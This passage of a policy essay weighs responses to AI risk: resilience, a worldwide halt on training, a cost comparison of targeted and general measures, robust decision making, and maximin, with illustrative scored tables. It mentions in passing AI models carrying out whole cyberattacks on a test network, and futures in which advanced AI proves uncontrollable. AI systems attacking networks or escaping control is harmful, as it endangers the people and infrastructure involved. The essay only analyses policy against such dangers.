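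Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. Speed matters because some damage can't be undone. For example, they say that unrest caused by a sudden disruption of the labour market would be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation. Yet Britain and other countries took decades to act on what they knew about smoking.

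In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor centre their policy on resilience. They reject probability estimates for AI catastrophe because there is no record of similar events or precise model to base them on. Instead, they look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions about AI are wrong. They sort resilience policies into four groups and think three will be useful whatever happens. Policies in those three groups include protecting the free press, increasing technical expertise in government, and building early warning systems.

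The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) takes its main evidence that resilience works from computer security, where automatic tools have long been far better than people at finding software flaws. Anybody could download these tools, yet they became core tools for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The transition was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites.

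The comparison supports less optimism now than when it was published in May 2026. A person using a flaw-finding tool still has to carry out the rest of the attack, but later that year AI models carried out whole attacks on the Zero Energy test network. This suggests that defenders have less time to adapt than they had with the older tools, though it doesn't show that defence is hopeless, because the network had no active defenders.

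Kapoor and Narayanan also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) tries to make resilience more attractive by presenting it as a core part of competition between countries rather than something that slows it.

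### When one measure makes another danger worse

A measure can be general and still do harm in some futures. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, finds that many misuse risks require "seemingly contradictory approaches". If small groups could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, governments might need much more surveillance to stop them. Martin also takes seriously the danger that this surveillance, though "genuinely necessary" at first, could help create a permanent dictatorship if officials kept expanding it after the threat had passed.

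Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar conflict in their fourth group of policies, which includes open models and competition among developers. These policies give defenders access to good tools and prevent everyone from depending on one company's model, but they could also make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and preparing to change course. That is reasonable for competition policy, which a government can revise, but a developer can't recall an open model after publishing it.

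Some of these conflicts are easier to avoid by intervening late on the path to harm. A government worried about biological weapons could monitor everybody's conversations with AI systems, or it could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Screening affects far fewer people, also works against a terrorist who learned biology from a textbook, and offers little to an official who wants to build a dictatorship. The two dangers Martin describes therefore don't call for opposite policies, at least for weapons that require trackable materials. The conflict over surveillance is harder to avoid for cyberattacks, which need no such materials.

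### Halting development

The earliest point to intervene is before anyone builds the system. In the *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, to be lowered as training methods improved. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he looks to governments to impose these restrictions, while stressing that all law ultimately rests on force.

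A halt is the most general measure available against superintelligence, because it would prevent failures whether or not anyone foresaw them. But it still needs a threat model, because officials have to know how somebody might build a superintelligence to decide what to prohibit. If they ban only large training runs, a developer who finds a way to use many small ones could still build one.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could enforce a lasting restriction. Controls on nuclear weapons rely on enriched uranium being hard to get, and they see no equivalent for AI, where the methods are widely known. They expect restricted access to keep dangerous abilities scarce for only a few months. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to watch more people and restrict more research. When the restrictions failed, a world that had relied on them alone would be badly prepared. This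 objection is stronger against restrictions on today's abilities than against a halt at the frontier, where only a few companies can afford the largest data centres, though their number will probably grow.

It matters whether people want a halt because they can't predict the result of building superintelligence or because they think they can. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think they can. In a passage from their book quoted in *Book Review*, they say careful reasoning can make the outcome "an easy call." If they are right, the case for a halt is overwhelming. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers their thesis unproven.

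Someone who is only uncertain can also support a halt, but needs to say what people would learn during it and what result would justify starting again. For example, researchers might use the time to develop better ways of checking a model's aims.

### A comparison at equal cost

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend and must choose between guarding against one scenario and paying for a general measure. Let *s* be the scenario's share of all expected harm from AI, *e* the fraction of that harm the targeted measure stops, and *d* the fraction of the prevented harm that comes back when attackers switch to something else. The targeted measure then removes this share of all harm:

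*s* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

Let *g* be the share of all harm that the general measure removes. Targeting is better if

*s* > *g* ÷ (*e* × (1 − *d*)).

Suppose a targeted measure stops half the harm in its scenario, but 40% of the stopped harm comes back, while a general measure removes 5% of all harm. The targeted measure prevents more harm only if *s*, the scenario's share of all harm, is greater than 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6), or about 17%. Since the shares of separate scenarios can't add up to more than 100%, at most five scenarios can pass this test at once.

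The AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 give an idea of which ones would. The table applies the same values of *e* and *d* to three categories of these losses.

| Target | Share of reported losses | Share a targeted measure removes | Better than the general measure's 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 71% | 21% | Yes |
| Business email compromise | 3.4% | 1.0% | No |
| Faked emergencies with a cloned voice | 0.6% | 0.2% | No |

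Only the broad category passes. A single plot does much worse because each added detail reduces its share of the total harm. Even if robots caused 1% of all harm from AI, and a tenth of that involved disguised cleaning robots, guarding against those robots would prevent only 0.03% of the total.

A targeted measure can still be better than the general one, because the 17% threshold depends on three uncertain numbers. If none of the prevented harm comes back, the threshold falls to 10%. If 80% comes back, it rises to 50%. Most studies of ordinary crime suggest that less than 40% would come back, but studies of terrorism are less encouraging. The share of harm that the general measure removes, *g*, matters just as much, and nobody has measured it for AI. If *g* is only 1%, the threshold falls to about 3%, and guarding against business email compromise becomes the better choice. People who recommend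 "resilience" without estimating its effect haven't shown that it is better than a targeted measure.

The comparison must also be made at equal cost. Suppose a firm's rule about phoning suppliers costs a fiftieth as much as the general measure, and that a fiftieth of the general budget would remove 0.1% of harm. The threshold is then about 0.3%, which the phone rule easily meets. Cheap precautions against fairly narrow threats can therefore be worthwhile even when expensive ones are not.

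The share *s* should also include everything the measure protects against, not just the story that inspired it. For example, the inventory check that the SweepBot story suggested would catch more than bombs. Even a very unlikely plot can lead to a measure that protects against a broad category of threats.

### What the comparison leaves out

People usually calculate a scenario's share of harm from a list of known harms, which makes every share too large if the list is incomplete. Martin discusses a 2019 survey that asked researchers to divide the probability of an AI catastrophe among five named scenarios and "Other". The median answer for "Other" was 20%. If a fifth of all harm comes from outside the list, a scenario that makes up 20% of the listed harm makes up only 16% of the total, and no longer passes the 17% test. The survey shows that people who study AI catastrophes don't think their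 own categories cover everything, but it is weak evidence for any exact figure, since the median researcher's confidence in these estimates was 2 out of 7.

Each extra dollar a government spends on the same measure also does less good. If the first million dollars for a general measure removes 5% of harm and the second removes another 2%, the threshold for spending the second million on a targeted measure falls to about 7%. A government should then split its budget so that the next dollar would do about as much good on either measure.

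The most serious omission is irreversible harm. Suppose that AI-assisted fraud costs a country 10 units a year, and that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that permanently destroys an economy worth 1,000 units a year. If an analyst counts only the first year of lost output, the disaster's expected cost is 1 unit a year and its share of all harm is 9%, which fails the test. If she counts 50 years, the expected cost rises to 50 units a year and the share to 83%.

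General measures also look worse in the second calculation if they only speed up recovery. A fund that reduced fraud losses by 5% would save half a unit, less than 1% of the total, and would do nothing about the disaster. So irreversibility favours prevention, which may mean a targeted safeguard, a cap on what any system can do, or a halt. The analyst still has to justify the one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, because counting more lost years will make almost any imaginable disaster pass the test.

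### Testing a policy against several futures

If nobody can agree on the probabilities, planners can look for a policy that does acceptably well in very different futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out this approach, now called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners use a computer model to test a proposed policy in many possible futures. They look for what the bad results have in common, change the policy to deal with it, and run the test again. In this method, a scenario is a set of conditions under which a policy fails. Even an unlikely scenario can be useful because it shows planners where the policy is weak.

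The method often measures performance by regret, the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the best result any available policy achieves there. The table compares three AI policies in three futures, using invented scores. Higher scores are better, and regret is in brackets.

| Policy | Misuse stays near today's level | Dangerous abilities spread fast | Advanced AI proves uncontrollable | Largest regret |
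|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release with strong defences | 100 (0) | 40 (20) | −100 (120) | 120 |
| Staged release with a halt prepared | 80 (20) | 60 (0) | −10 (30) | 30 |
| Immediate halt | 10 (90) | 20 (40) | 20 (0) | 90 |

Staged release is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it is never more than 30 points behind the best policy. Someone who wanted to avoid a large regret would choose it without having to judge which future is most likely.

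Planners next look for conditions under which the chosen policy would fail. Its score of −10 in the last future assumes that people notice the danger in time to halt. If the warning comes too late, the score might be −100, as with open release. The policy's largest regret then rises from 30 to 120, and an immediate halt becomes the safer choice. Because the policy depends on early warning, planners could improve it by giving outside inspectors access to models before release, or by agreeing in advance on which test result would trigger the halt.

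Planners can use probabilities at this point, now that the question is narrower. Suppose the first two futures are equally likely. If the warning comes in time, the immediate halt has a better average score than staged release only if the chance of uncontrollable AI is above about 65%. If the warning always comes too late, that threshold falls to about 31%. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance well above both thresholds, and many of their critics would put it well below both. For people who would put it in between, at 40% or 50%, the main question is whether a warning would come in time.

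The method still depends on some judgements. Somebody chose the three futures, and all three policies could fail in a fourth. The scores also reflect values. A person who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than a lost decade of growth would give it a much larger negative score. Even adding a policy that nobody would choose can change which of the others has the smallest maximum regret, because the new policy may raise the best result in one of the futures. Planners should check whether reasonable changes to the table would change their choice.

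### When to plan for the worst case

A more cautious rule is maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible result is the least bad. In the table, the worst results are −100 for open release, −10 for staged release and 10 for an immediate halt. The halt is therefore the maximin choice, although it gives up 90 points if misuse stays near today's level.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in *Maximin* (2020) that the maximin rule is in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but attractive under some conditions. His *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) examines those conditions, with AI as one example. Sunstein first asks whether officials need the rule at all. Suppose a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, but nobody can say where in that range. Officials don't need the rule in this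 case, because the regulation is worthwhile even at the low end.

For harder cases, he starts from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought maximin was reasonable when the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares little about any gain above what the cautious choice guarantees, and would find the worst results of the other choices intolerable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adapted these conditions to environmental policy. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If we know nothing about the odds, the second option is clearly better. Gardiner added that the threat has to be realistic, because otherwise anybody could block any policy by inventing a horrible result.

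Economists have objected that only a person with an infinite fear of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this is wrong because it assumes that people know the probabilities and ignore them. If there are no probabilities to know, a person who follows maximin isn't ignoring anything. Sunstein takes more seriously the objection that such complete uncertainty is rare. Officials can often say, for example, that a catastrophe has a chance between 1% and 5%, and that may be enough for an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

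For the cases that remain, Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad results, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a new technology, rather than banning it, could bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin requires a ban, but a ban would be foolish because a country can easily bear a loss of $10 million. If the possible loss were the death of everyone in the country, a ban would be much easier to defend.

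He also points out that a society may face many possible catastrophes at once. If it spends as much as it can on eliminating one of them, it may have nothing left for the others, or for lesser dangers that are almost certain to occur. Anyone who uses maximin to justify spending on one AI disaster faces this problem, because the same reasoning supports equal spending on engineered diseases, nuclear war and every other disaster with a terrible worst case.

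Maximin also depends on scenarios, because officials need a list of possible results to find the worst one. They can't apply the rule to dangers that nobody has thought of. Adding a scenario to the list can also change which policy they should choose under the rule. In the *Time* article, Yudkowsky accepted that enforcing a halt might require an air strike on another country's data centre. If we add a future in which such a strike starts a war, and give the halt a score of −150 there, the halt has the lowest worst-case score of the three policies. Officials using maximin would then choose staged release, provided that it avoids the war.

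Rawls's second condition is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. A supporter of a halt can answer that a halt would only delay those gains, while extinction would end them permanently. This makes a halt more reasonable than a permanent ban. But a person who dies during the halt from a disease that AI could have helped to cure would never receive those gains. Supporters would have a stronger case if they said how long they expected the halt to last and what would end it.
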